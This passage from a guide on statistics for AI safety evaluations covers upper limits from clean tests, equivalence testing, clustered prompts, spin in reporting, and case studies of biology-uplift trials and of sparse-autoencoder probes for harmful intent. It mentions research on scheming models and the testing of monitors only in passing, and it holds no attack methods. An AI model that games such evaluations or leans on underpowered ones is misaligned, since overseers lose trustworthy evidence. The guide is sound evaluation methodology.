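The 2 appears because a harmful answer to any one prompt is twice as likely at the elevated rate. This ratio corresponds to 2.77 bits. Kaur concludes that the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as the single harm.

The arithmetic is correct, and both ratios are below 1, so both results favour the lower harm rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and one with half that rate would produce two or three. A single harmful answer is fewer than either rate predicts, so it is mild good news. Kaur acknowledges this, but the abstract describes the clean result as "outweighing a single reproduced failure", which could mislead readers into thinking that the failure favours the higher rate.

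If the elevated rate of harmful answers is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a single harmful answer in 520 prompts favours the elevated rate by about 1.5 to 1. A clean result favours the acceptable rate by only 1.3 to 1. A model that produces harm once in every 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the harm is rarer than that.

The support assistant's 40 clean conversations are even weaker evidence. They favour a disclosure rate of 2.5% over one of 5% by 2.8 to 1, and a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by 1.2 to 1. These ratios depend on which two rates we compare, and the true rate may be neither of them.

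A team can also get more evidence by using skilled testers instead of adding prompts. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign found nothing, that would provide 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, almost as much as the 520 clean answers. But if the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, finding nothing would provide no evidence. To use this argument, a team has to measure how often its testers succeed against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that figure.

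#### The limit covers only the cases sampled

The 7.2% limit applies to conversations like the 40 in the study, in which ordinary clients asked ordinary questions in the weeks after launch. If none of them tried to trick the assistant into revealing another client's address, the study sets no limit on how often such an attempt would work. If the assistant never had access to anyone's personal data during those weeks, the clean result is even weaker evidence that it would protect such data.

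The same problem affects test sets. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two similar test sets, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the chatbot questions. Applying a limit from these prompts to everyday use therefore requires a further argument. The gap isn't necessarily a flaw, because these test sets are meant to resemble attacks.

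*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The investigator read all the support assistant's conversations in full but may not have recognised a client's account number as personal data.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Suppose the organisation later rewrites the instructions in plainer language and wants to confirm that this hasn't affected safety. A non-significant result won't confirm it, because a very small study would almost always produce one. Treating such a result as proof of no effect is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.

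Researchers use *equivalence testing* to check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter, since no procedure can prove that a difference is exactly zero. The researcher fixes an equivalence margin in advance, say 5 percentage points in either direction, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 5 points or more and the other to rule out a rise that large. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the study supports equivalence within that margin.

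A simpler way to get practically the same answer is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

Suppose the organisation collects 400 conversations per version and finds unsafe advice in 40 under the earlier wording and 42 under the plainer one. The difference is −0.5 points, with a 90% interval from about −4 to +3. The whole interval lies between −5 and +5, which supports equivalence. The support assistant's original plan is slightly stricter because it uses a 95% interval for every rule. That interval runs from −4.8 to +3.7, so the conclusion is the same.

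The original result of 10 against 4 supports neither a difference nor equivalence. Its 95% interval includes zero, and its 90% interval, from about +1 to +29, extends far beyond the margin. Although the 90% interval excludes zero, it can't support a claim of reduction, because the plan requires a 95% interval for that claim.

No result from 40 conversations per version could have supported equivalence with this margin. Even if every conversation had been clean, Newcombe's 90% interval would have run from about −6 to +6 percentage points. If both versions have a true rate of 10%, the organisation needs roughly 620 conversations per version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With 400 per version, it has only about an even chance, so the result of 40 against 42 involved some luck.

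A study can also find a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter, as Gringras did for two of the scaffolds. Lakens therefore lists four possible outcomes: different, equivalent, both, or neither.

#### Choosing the margin

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the same 800 conversations would be inconclusive. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a well-justified margin. Patients rate their lower back pain on a 100-millimetre line, and 9 millimetres is about the smallest change at which they report feeling slightly better.

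Lakens suggests that researchers with no such benchmark could use the smallest effect their study has enough participants to detect. That is reasonable in basic psychology, where it may be unclear which effects matter. It would suit a safety study poorly, because a smaller sample would give the organisation a wider margin and make a dangerous change easier to call unimportant. The organisation should instead decide how many additional clients it would accept receiving unsafe advice. A margin of 5 points allows unsafe advice in up to 5 more of every 100 conversations, which may already be too many.

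### Repeated runs are not new cases

A team with eight test prompts can run each one five times and collect 40 replies. Analysing these as 40 independent cases overstates the evidence, because a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once will probably do so again.

The size of the problem depends on the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, which is the share of the variation that lies between prompts rather than between runs of the same prompt. With m runs of each prompt, the effective number of cases is approximately:

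effective number = total replies / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.7, the 40 replies carry about as much information as 40/3.8, or between 10 and 11, independent ones. If ρ is 1, every run of a prompt gives the same result and the team has only eight cases. With no unsafe replies, the upper limit would then be 31% instead of 7.2%.

Different prompts can also be too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school maths problems made from templates, in which only details such as names and numbers change. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the model's score varied from set to set. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals were just as narrow as with 100, and they contained the true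 score only 51% of the time.

Qiu also studied programming tasks from 12 software projects, where clustering within each project was much weaker (ρ was typically about 0.03). Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random increased the standard deviation by about a quarter.

The best remedy is to use more prompts and run each one fewer times. If a team already has repeated runs, it can calculate one score per prompt and treat the prompts as the cases. Qiu estimated ρ from earlier data and widened the interval to match, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy scores. This worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

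Published reports don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that used 328 prompts and sampled five replies to each. The company reported that four prompts, or about 1.2%, produced at least one harmful reply. Users receive individual replies, so the rate per reply matters too, but readers can't calculate it because the company didn't publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

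In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance for AI evaluations. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure accuracy on the fixed set as precisely as a team likes, but they can't make up for having only eight prompts when the team wants to estimate accuracy on the wider population.

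The support assistant's study avoids clustering by client, because it counts only each client's first conversation.

### Several dimensions and early stopping

A study that tests several dimensions without naming a primary one needs a stricter threshold for each.

The simplest adjustment, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with five tests a p-value has to be below 0.01 to count as significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Suppose the five p-values are 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni. The second is also significant under Holm, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, but the procedure stops at the third because 0.03 is above 0.0167.

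Either method makes real effects harder to detect, which is a problem in a study that already has too few cases. Missing a harm can be worse than raising a false alarm, so a team might reasonably apply the adjustment to claims that the new version is better but still investigate any sign that it is worse.

Some researchers want a stricter threshold even for a single test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns experiments on how access to AI affects people, sets it at 0.005 for new causal claims. At that level, the support assistant's study would need about 170 conversations per version instead of 100.

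Stopping when the result looks good also calls for a stricter threshold. One extra test raises the chance of a false finding to about 8%. If the investigator tests the data after every eight conversations per version, up to 40, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false finding is roughly 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%.

An organisation that needs to check its results early can do so safely if it registers the number of looks and uses a stricter significance threshold at each. For five evenly spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%.

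### Frequentist and Bayesian answers

Confidence intervals and p-values are *frequentist*, which means they describe how often a method would go wrong if researchers repeated the study many times. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often such intervals would contain the true difference across those repeats, not the probability that this particular interval contains it, although people often read it that way. *Bayesian* methods do give probabilities of that kind, but the analyst has to state a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the study.

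A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. For results of 10 of 40 and 4 of 40, the Bayesian 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +31 percentage points, almost the same as Newcombe's. The analyst can also report a probability of about 96% that the new instructions reduced unsafe advice, and a 12% probability that the difference is within 5 points in either direction. Managers may find these probabilities easier to use than an interval that includes zero.

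The 96% isn't stronger evidence than the frequentist result, because it comes from the same 80 conversations and depends on the prior. If the analyst instead uses a prior equivalent to 40 earlier conversations under each version, with 4 unsafe in each set, the estimated reduction halves to 7.5 points and the probability that there was any reduction falls to about 92%. This is a better use of the evidence if those earlier conversations took place. But an analyst could also invent them to influence the result, so the registration should specify the prior.

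Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods partly because they extend easily to clustered and paired data. In their simulations of small clustered evaluations, only the Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage. Their main tests gave this method an advantage because they drew the true rates from the prior it assumed. When they repeated the tests with other priors, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of bell-curve intervals. However, bell-curve intervals are a weak comparison, and Wilson's frequentist interval also did well for a single rate.

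For the 40 clean conversations, a uniform prior gives an upper limit of 7.0%, close to the frequentist 7.2%. This prior is unrealistic here, because it makes an assistant that leaks personal data in 90% of conversations as plausible as one that leaks it in 1%. When a harm is rare, a more realistic prior may affect the upper limit more than 40 conversations do.

The two approaches also treat early stopping differently. A Bayesian probability doesn't depend on why the investigator stopped, if the prior and the model of the data are sound. But an investigator who keeps collecting data until that probability reaches 95% will still too often announce an improvement when there is none. An organisation that wants to limit false announcements therefore needs a stopping rule with either approach.

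NIST's guidance recommends choosing a statistical model explicitly and disclosing its assumptions. It demonstrates one option, the *generalised linear mixed model*, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI system. In tests with 22 language models, this often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. Both documents concern benchmarks, in which many systems answer the same questions. The support assistant's study has only two versions, 80 different clients and one grade per conversation, which is too little data to estimate how difficult each conversation was. Newcombe's interval requires fewer assumptions.

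## Reporting negative and inconclusive findings

In the support assistant study, unsafe advice occurred in 10 of 40 conversations under the old instructions and 4 of 40 under the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 31 percentage points to a rise of 2. Summarizing this main result as either "no difference was found" or "a promising 60% reduction" would mislead the managers who have to decide whether to keep the new instructions.

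"No difference was found" suggests that the study showed the two versions to be equally safe. The investigator observed a fairly large difference but can't rule out that chance produced it. The claim of a 60% reduction is arithmetically correct, since 10% is 60% lower than 25%, but it leaves out the uncertainty. A 95% interval for the relative change runs from a reduction of 86% to an increase of 17%. The word "promising" only expresses the investigator's hopes.

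The standard warning against the first mistake is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note that the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it had merely failed to reach significance. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

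### Five outcomes and how to word them

Where the confidence interval lies relative to zero and the equivalence margin determines what the investigator may claim. The table uses a margin of 5 percentage points, and positive numbers mean less unsafe advice under the new instructions. Only the third row contains the study's real counts.

| Outcome | Example | May write | May not write |
|---|---|---|---|
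| Effect shown: the whole interval is above zero | 25 of 100 against 10 of 100; interval +4 to +25 | "The new instructions reduced unsafe advice by 15 points (95% interval 4 to 25)." | "The assistant is now safe." |
| Too small to matter: the whole interval is inside the margin | 40 of 400 against 42 of 400; interval −4.8 to +3.7 | "Any change in unsafe advice was smaller than 5 points." | "The two versions are identical." |
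| Inconclusive: the interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin | 10 of 40 against 4 of 40; interval −2 to +31 | "We could not tell whether the new instructions changed how often the assistant gives unsafe advice. The data fit anything from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 2." | "No difference was found." "A promising 60% reduction." |
| Harm shown: the whole interval is below zero | 10 of 100 against 25 of 100; interval −25 to −4 | "The new instructions increased unsafe advice by 15 points (95% interval 4 to 25)." | "The results were mixed." |
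| Failed test: the measurement did not work | The grader missed 8 of 10 planted unsafe conversations | "We could not measure unsafe advice, because the grader missed most of the known examples." | "We found little unsafe advice." |

Even the result in the first row should be reported with some restraint. The lower limit of 4 points is inside the margin, so the reduction could still be too small to matter, and one conversation in ten remains unsafe. For the fourth row, the report should state the bad result first, so as not to soften it, and can then include better news, such as a fall in unjustified refusals.

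A count of zero needs the same care. The investigator may write "We found no disclosures of personal data in 40 conversations, so a rate above about 7% is unlikely", but not "The assistant does not disclose personal data". Kaur recommends that AI companies report an upper limit too. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174, and a company can calculate this from numbers it already has. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests.

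#### When the test itself failed

Researchers often report a failed test as an inconclusive one, but the two call for different responses. Collecting more conversations can settle an inconclusive study, but it can't fix a study whose grader misses most unsafe advice, or one in which a software fault gave everybody the old instructions. With that fault, the counts could still be 10 and 4, but both would come from the old version, so the difference would not be evidence of improvement.

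To detect grading failures, a colleague can slip ten invented conversations containing known unsafe advice among the 80. These are *positive controls*, cases in which a working test should find something. The investigator should register the pass mark, say eight out of ten, before grading starts. Otherwise, it would be tempting to declare the test broken only when the result was unwelcome.

### Who has to prove what

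Most medical trials test whether a treatment works, and the people who want to sell it have to prove that it does. A small or careless trial usually hurts their case, because the interval around the estimated effect is wide and includes zero. The support assistant's investigator also has the burden of proof when claiming that the new instructions reduce unsafe advice. If the evidence is inconclusive, the claim is unproven and the organisation shouldn't rely on it.

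The incentive reverses when an organisation wants to show that a change does no harm. Under the registered rule, it then benefits from testing less, because a smaller test is more likely to miss any harm. Suppose the organisation wants to move the assistant to a cheaper language model, and compares the two models on 10 conversations each. Even if the switch raised the rate of unsafe advice from 10% to 30%, the rule would miss the rise about 86% of the time. The report could then truthfully state "We found no evidence of increased harm", and the managers could take that as permission to go ahead.

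Whoever wants to deploy the system should therefore have to show that the interval rules out any rise larger than the margin, which statisticians call a *non-inferiority test*. The result of 10 against 4 would pass such a test because its interval excludes a rise of more than about 2 points, but a lenient grader could also have produced that result. The registered plan didn't include this test, so the investigator could report the finding only as exploratory.

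Calling a result "inconclusive" can also hide the failure of a safeguard. Suppose the organisation adds a filter to block requests for dangerous medical advice and tries 20 such requests with the filter and 20 without it. Twelve get through without the filter and 9 with it. The interval for the difference runs from −15 to +41 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. But the filter still let through 9 of 20 dangerous requests, or 45% (95% interval 26% to 66%). If the organisation needed a filter that stops nearly all of them, the study has clearly shown that this one doesn't, and the report should open with that finding.

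Someone who claims that a deployed system is dangerous needs evidence too, as Summerfield and colleagues argued about research on scheming. It takes much less evidence to justify a closer look, and a single disclosure of personal data may be enough.

#### How strict should the statistics be?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of whether AI helps people cause harm should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want such studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, compared with the usual 80%. They also want researchers to use lenient corrections for multiple tests and report both the corrected and uncorrected p-values. When a result is not significant, they want researchers to test for equivalence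 instead of writing "no significant difference".

This conflicts with the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. A strict threshold makes sense for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. But in a misuse study, the causal claim is that AI helped people do something dangerous, and a strict threshold makes that danger harder to report. A team could reasonably use a strict threshold before announcing a benefit and a looser one before investigating a harm, if it registers both.

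Kaur offers a way to turn the burden of proof into a number. Someone first decides how much worse it would be to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur then sets the likelihood ratio that a clean test must reach before deployment:

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds that the model is unsafe)

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe has to be 0.01 or lower. To meet that standard, a model has to answer 915 prompts without a harmful answer to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. People will disagree about the factor of 100, but arguing over a stated number is better than arguing over whether a test felt thorough.

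### Spin

*Spin* is wording that makes a result look more favourable than it is. In the best-known count, from 2010, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomised medical trials published in December 2006. Each trial had a clearly identified primary outcome on which the treatments did not differ significantly. Two readers independently checked each article for spin using a standard form.

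Spin appeared in the titles of 13 articles (18%), the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and the conclusions of 36 main texts (50%). It was somewhat more common in the abstract than in the main text, and the abstract is the part that busy people read.

Some authors highlighted a significant result elsewhere, such as a secondary outcome, a subgroup or an improvement within one group. Others treated the non-significant result as proof that the treatments worked equally well, or emphasised a benefit despite it. The support assistant's investigator could do all of this without stating a false number. They could open the report with a fall in unjustified refusals, point out that the new version did especially well with first-time clients, and describe the main result as a trend towards safety.

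Later counts are similar. Jellison and colleagues (2020) found spin in the abstracts of 65 (56%) of 116 trials in psychiatry and psychology journals with non-significant primary outcomes. These figures depend on the raters' judgement of what counts as spin, and they don't show that anyone intended to mislead. Researchers who believe in a treatment may sincerely see a trend. AI safety has no comparable count, but researchers in the field often have a stake in the system or safeguard they test.

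The effect of spin on readers' judgments is less certain. In a 2014 experiment, Boutron and colleagues randomly gave 300 clinicians either the original abstract of a cancer trial or a version with the spin removed. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). In a 2017 experiment with Japanese doctors, Shinohara and colleagues detected no difference in how beneficial the doctors judged a treatment after reading an overstated conclusion.

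### A null result from the biology laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether language models help beginners acquire laboratory skills that somebody could misuse. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked on five tasks for eight weeks without help from staff. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

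In this study, a higher success rate with models would be bad news. The registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of 76 without them (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The result is inconclusive in relative terms, because the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. It is more informative in percentage points, where Newcombe's method gives an interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The data rule out a rise as large as the one Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around, from 18.8% to 40.4%. Whether a rise of up to 7 points is reassuring depends on the margin, and it may not be for a skill that could contribute to a pandemic.

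So few people succeeded that the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They disclose this and their changes to the plan. For example, they lowered the success threshold for one core task after the study had ended but before they learned which group was which.

#### How the researchers worded it

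The abstract gives the primary result first, with both percentages and the p-value. It concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" beginners' success at complex laboratory work, but also reports a modest benefit. The claim of no substantial increase is fair if "substantially" means the 15 or 20 points that people had expected, but too strong if it means a doubling.

The "modest benefit" comes from the secondary and later analyses. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" performance on this task. That claim is too strong for a p-value of 0.059, even though those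 with models also finished the task about six days earlier.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, an analysis they label as post hoc. It estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% Bayesian interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

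In a drug trial, this much attention to favourable secondary results would look like spin. Here the secondary results suggest danger, so omitting them would have made the models look safer. Hong and colleagues handled most of this well by putting the registered result first and labelling what came later.

The public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, is looser. It reports "a positive trend", with the group using models ahead at 16 of 17 steps. This is weaker evidence than 16 heads in 17 coin tosses, because the same people attempted all the steps, and someone who gets past one step is more likely to get past the next. Directly after the percentages for the primary outcome, the summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the effect on the average novice, but that range comes from the post hoc model, and the registered comparison has a wider one. Active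 Site does state that the result was not significant and that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

#### How other people read it

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, calls the result very informative because it surprised most experts and established how often beginners succeed without AI, which people had disputed. The article also warns against judging risk from trials like this alone. Participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models.

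The surprise is on record because forecasters made predictions before they saw the results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and re-estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems about right, because the trial studied only one kind of user and ruled out a large effect but not a moderate effect.

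People also disagreed about why the result was null. Some thought laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't teach, while others thought the models of 2025 were too weak. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and focused on choosing the right materials, a step that participants could complete on a computer.

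The original analysis recorded only 4 participants with access to models as failing at this step, because it counted people as successful if they requested the right materials, even if they also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what participants used in their final attempt and found that 27 had failed. The models had often given bad advice, though they report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The recoding leaves the primary result unchanged but weakens one explanation for it. Rodriguez and colleagues could recode the data only because the trial had kept detailed records.

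The laboratory trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not produce a large increase in the share of beginners who completed three laboratory tasks in eight weeks. The broader claim that language models don't help beginners with biology would be false, because they have helped with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

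### The 2024 dispute over GPT-4

An earlier study shows how much can depend on the significance threshold. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested how well 50 biology experts and 50 students could find information about making biological threats. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, as well as the internet. Expert graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

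On a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI tested the two groups separately on five tasks and five measures, making 50 comparisons, and applied a Bonferroni correction. If the correction covered all 50, a p-value had to be below 0.001 to count as significant. None of the differences was significant. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

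OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the study's Bonferroni correction had hidden a risk. Researchers use this correction to guard against searching many unrelated tests for a significant result, but this study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that a single test of that question needed no correction.

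Marcus is right that total accuracy would have been a sensible primary outcome. But someone who picks it afterwards already knows that it gives a significant result, so the argument would be much stronger if OpenAI had named it in advance. Registering a primary outcome would also have prevented the dispute.

Some of Marcus's own evidence is open to the false positives that a Bonferroni correction guards against, because it singles out one of five tasks. On that task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and Marcus describes the experts with GPT-4 as four times as likely to succeed. The interval for the difference runs from −6 to +31 percentage points. Marcus also compares the experts' better results on all five tasks to five coin tosses that all come up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That calculation assumes the results were independent, which they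 were not, because the same people did all five tasks.

The words "at most" are a bigger problem than the correction. They imply an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant test can't establish. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and that statistical methods designed to avoid false alarms may be poorly suited to safety research. It also wrote that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find dangerous information. An interval around the 0.88 points would have conveyed all of this better than the summary.

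Others simplified the result further. One online post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, although its text explained that the study was too small to detect small effects. The author later added a note about Marcus's criticism. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought OpenAI might have overstated its conclusion for another reason, which was that the study tested access to information, not the ability to make anything. Walsh made a similar criticism of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which had concluded that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" after testing only whether teams could write better plans.

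GPT-4 is long outdated, and neither side's reading of this study reveals much about current models.

### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

Negative results can also be about safety methods. A language model internally represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept, which would help them see what the model is doing.

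In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use the model's activations directly. The team announced that, partly because of this result, it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

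The comparison with a simple alternative made the result useful. A detector built on a sparse autoencoder might catch most harmful prompts and look like a success until somebody tried the simpler method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. Sparse autoencoders first seemed promising for tasks such as finding poor-quality data, but the researchers achieved similar results without them. The researchers can't rule out that the method is useful for other tasks.

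"Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent" is a good model for wording a negative result because it names the task and the alternative. "Sparse autoencoders don't work" would be a claim about the whole method based on only a few comparisons. The announcement about priorities is a decision that also depends on what else the team could do with its time. Another team could read the same results and continue working on sparse autoencoders.

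### Where to publish

Smith and colleagues published their findings as an online post because they didn't think they were a good fit for a paper. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites the post among the negative results that motivated its tests. Kantamneni and colleagues published work on a closely related question at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. A negative result can get into such a venue if it tests something many people believe in and compares it with a strong alternative.

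A small evaluation of one organisation's assistant probably won't, but there are other options:

- **The registry.** The investigator can attach the final report to the original registration. This costs nothing, and anyone who finds the plan will also find the result.
- **A preprint server or online forum.** Publication is quick, but nobody has to review the work first.
- **A specialist workshop.** *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, for machine learning, and *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* both invite results of this kind.
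- **A journal that doesn't require a striking result.** *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested.
- **A registered report.** The team has to apply before it collects any data.

The investigator should at least record the support assistant findings in the registry. A short online post would also help other organisations that are writing similar instructions. If clients' conversations are confidential, the investigator can still publish the counts, the rubric and the intervals.

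#### Would this flood readers with weak studies?

Thousands of small, inconclusive studies would take a long time to read, and most would teach a reader very little on their own. They could also create false confidence. Someone might count twenty studies that found no significant harm as twenty pieces of evidence for safety, even if each study was too small to detect one.

But weak studies can be informative when combined. Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which had statistically significant results. Researchers who combined the trials found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognise the benefit because most of the trials looked like failures on their own.

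The same could happen with support assistants. If a second organisation tested the same instructions and also found 10 unsafe conversations against 4, the combined counts would be 20 of 80 and 8 of 80. The interval would then run from +3 to +27 points and exclude zero, although each study was inconclusive. This works only if organisations publish all their results, because combining only the impressive ones would exaggerate the effect. Combining studies also doesn't remove a bias they share, for example if the graders in each study wrote the instructions they were testing.

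The objection is a good reason to keep these reports short and easy to search. A page with the counts, the interval and a link to the plan is enough for someone who wants to combine studies, and everyone else can ignore it. A failed test needs even less space, perhaps a paragraph on the registry explaining what went wrong so that the next team can avoid it, and it should be left out of combined analyses.

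## Assembling the report, and checking someone else's

The investigator studying the support assistant now has a registered plan, 80 graded conversations, a confidence interval and a table of deviations. The report should include enough of this for a stranger to check the conclusion without contacting the investigator. Two or three pages are enough for a study this small.

### What to disclose, and where

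| Item | What to include | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A link to the plan, its date and the launch date | Abstract and start of the methods |
| Dimensions | A result for all five, in the order of the registration | One results table |
| Graders | How many, what part they had in building the system, and whether they knew the version | Abstract and methods |
| Reliability | An agreement figure such as kappa, with its interval, or a sentence stating that none exists | Beside the main result |
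| Counts | Both numbers behind every percentage | Everywhere, including the abstract |
| Deviations | The full deviation table | After the methods, with any change to the primary dimension also in the abstract |
| Data and rubric | Links, or the reason for withholding them | End of the report |

The registration date means little without the launch date next to it, because a plan "registered in March" could have been registered before deployment or three weeks into it.

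Each of the five dimensions needs a row in the results table, even if nothing changed. If the investigator left out unjustified refusals because the counts were dull, readers might suspect that the missing counts were bad.

Readers can't tell the size of a study from percentages alone. A fall from 25% to 10% could come from 20 conversations per version, 40 or 400. Newcombe's intervals for the difference would be −9 to +38 points, −2 to +31 and +10 to +20 respectively, so only the largest study would support a claim of improvement.

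If nobody else graded the conversations, the investigator should say so in the report. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether there was no second grader or whether one disagreed so often that the investigator left out the agreement rate.

The organisation can't publish its clients' conversations, but it can publish the rubric, the invented borderline examples and a table with one row per conversation. Each row would give the version, the five grades and whether the conversation took place before the model update. Anyone could recalculate the results from that table.

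ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, similarly recommends that when a test set is too dangerous to release, evaluators describe how they built and checked it, and possibly add synthetic examples. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, suggest another option, in which the developer gives the withheld details to an independent body and prints that body's statement in the report.

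### What belongs in the title and abstract

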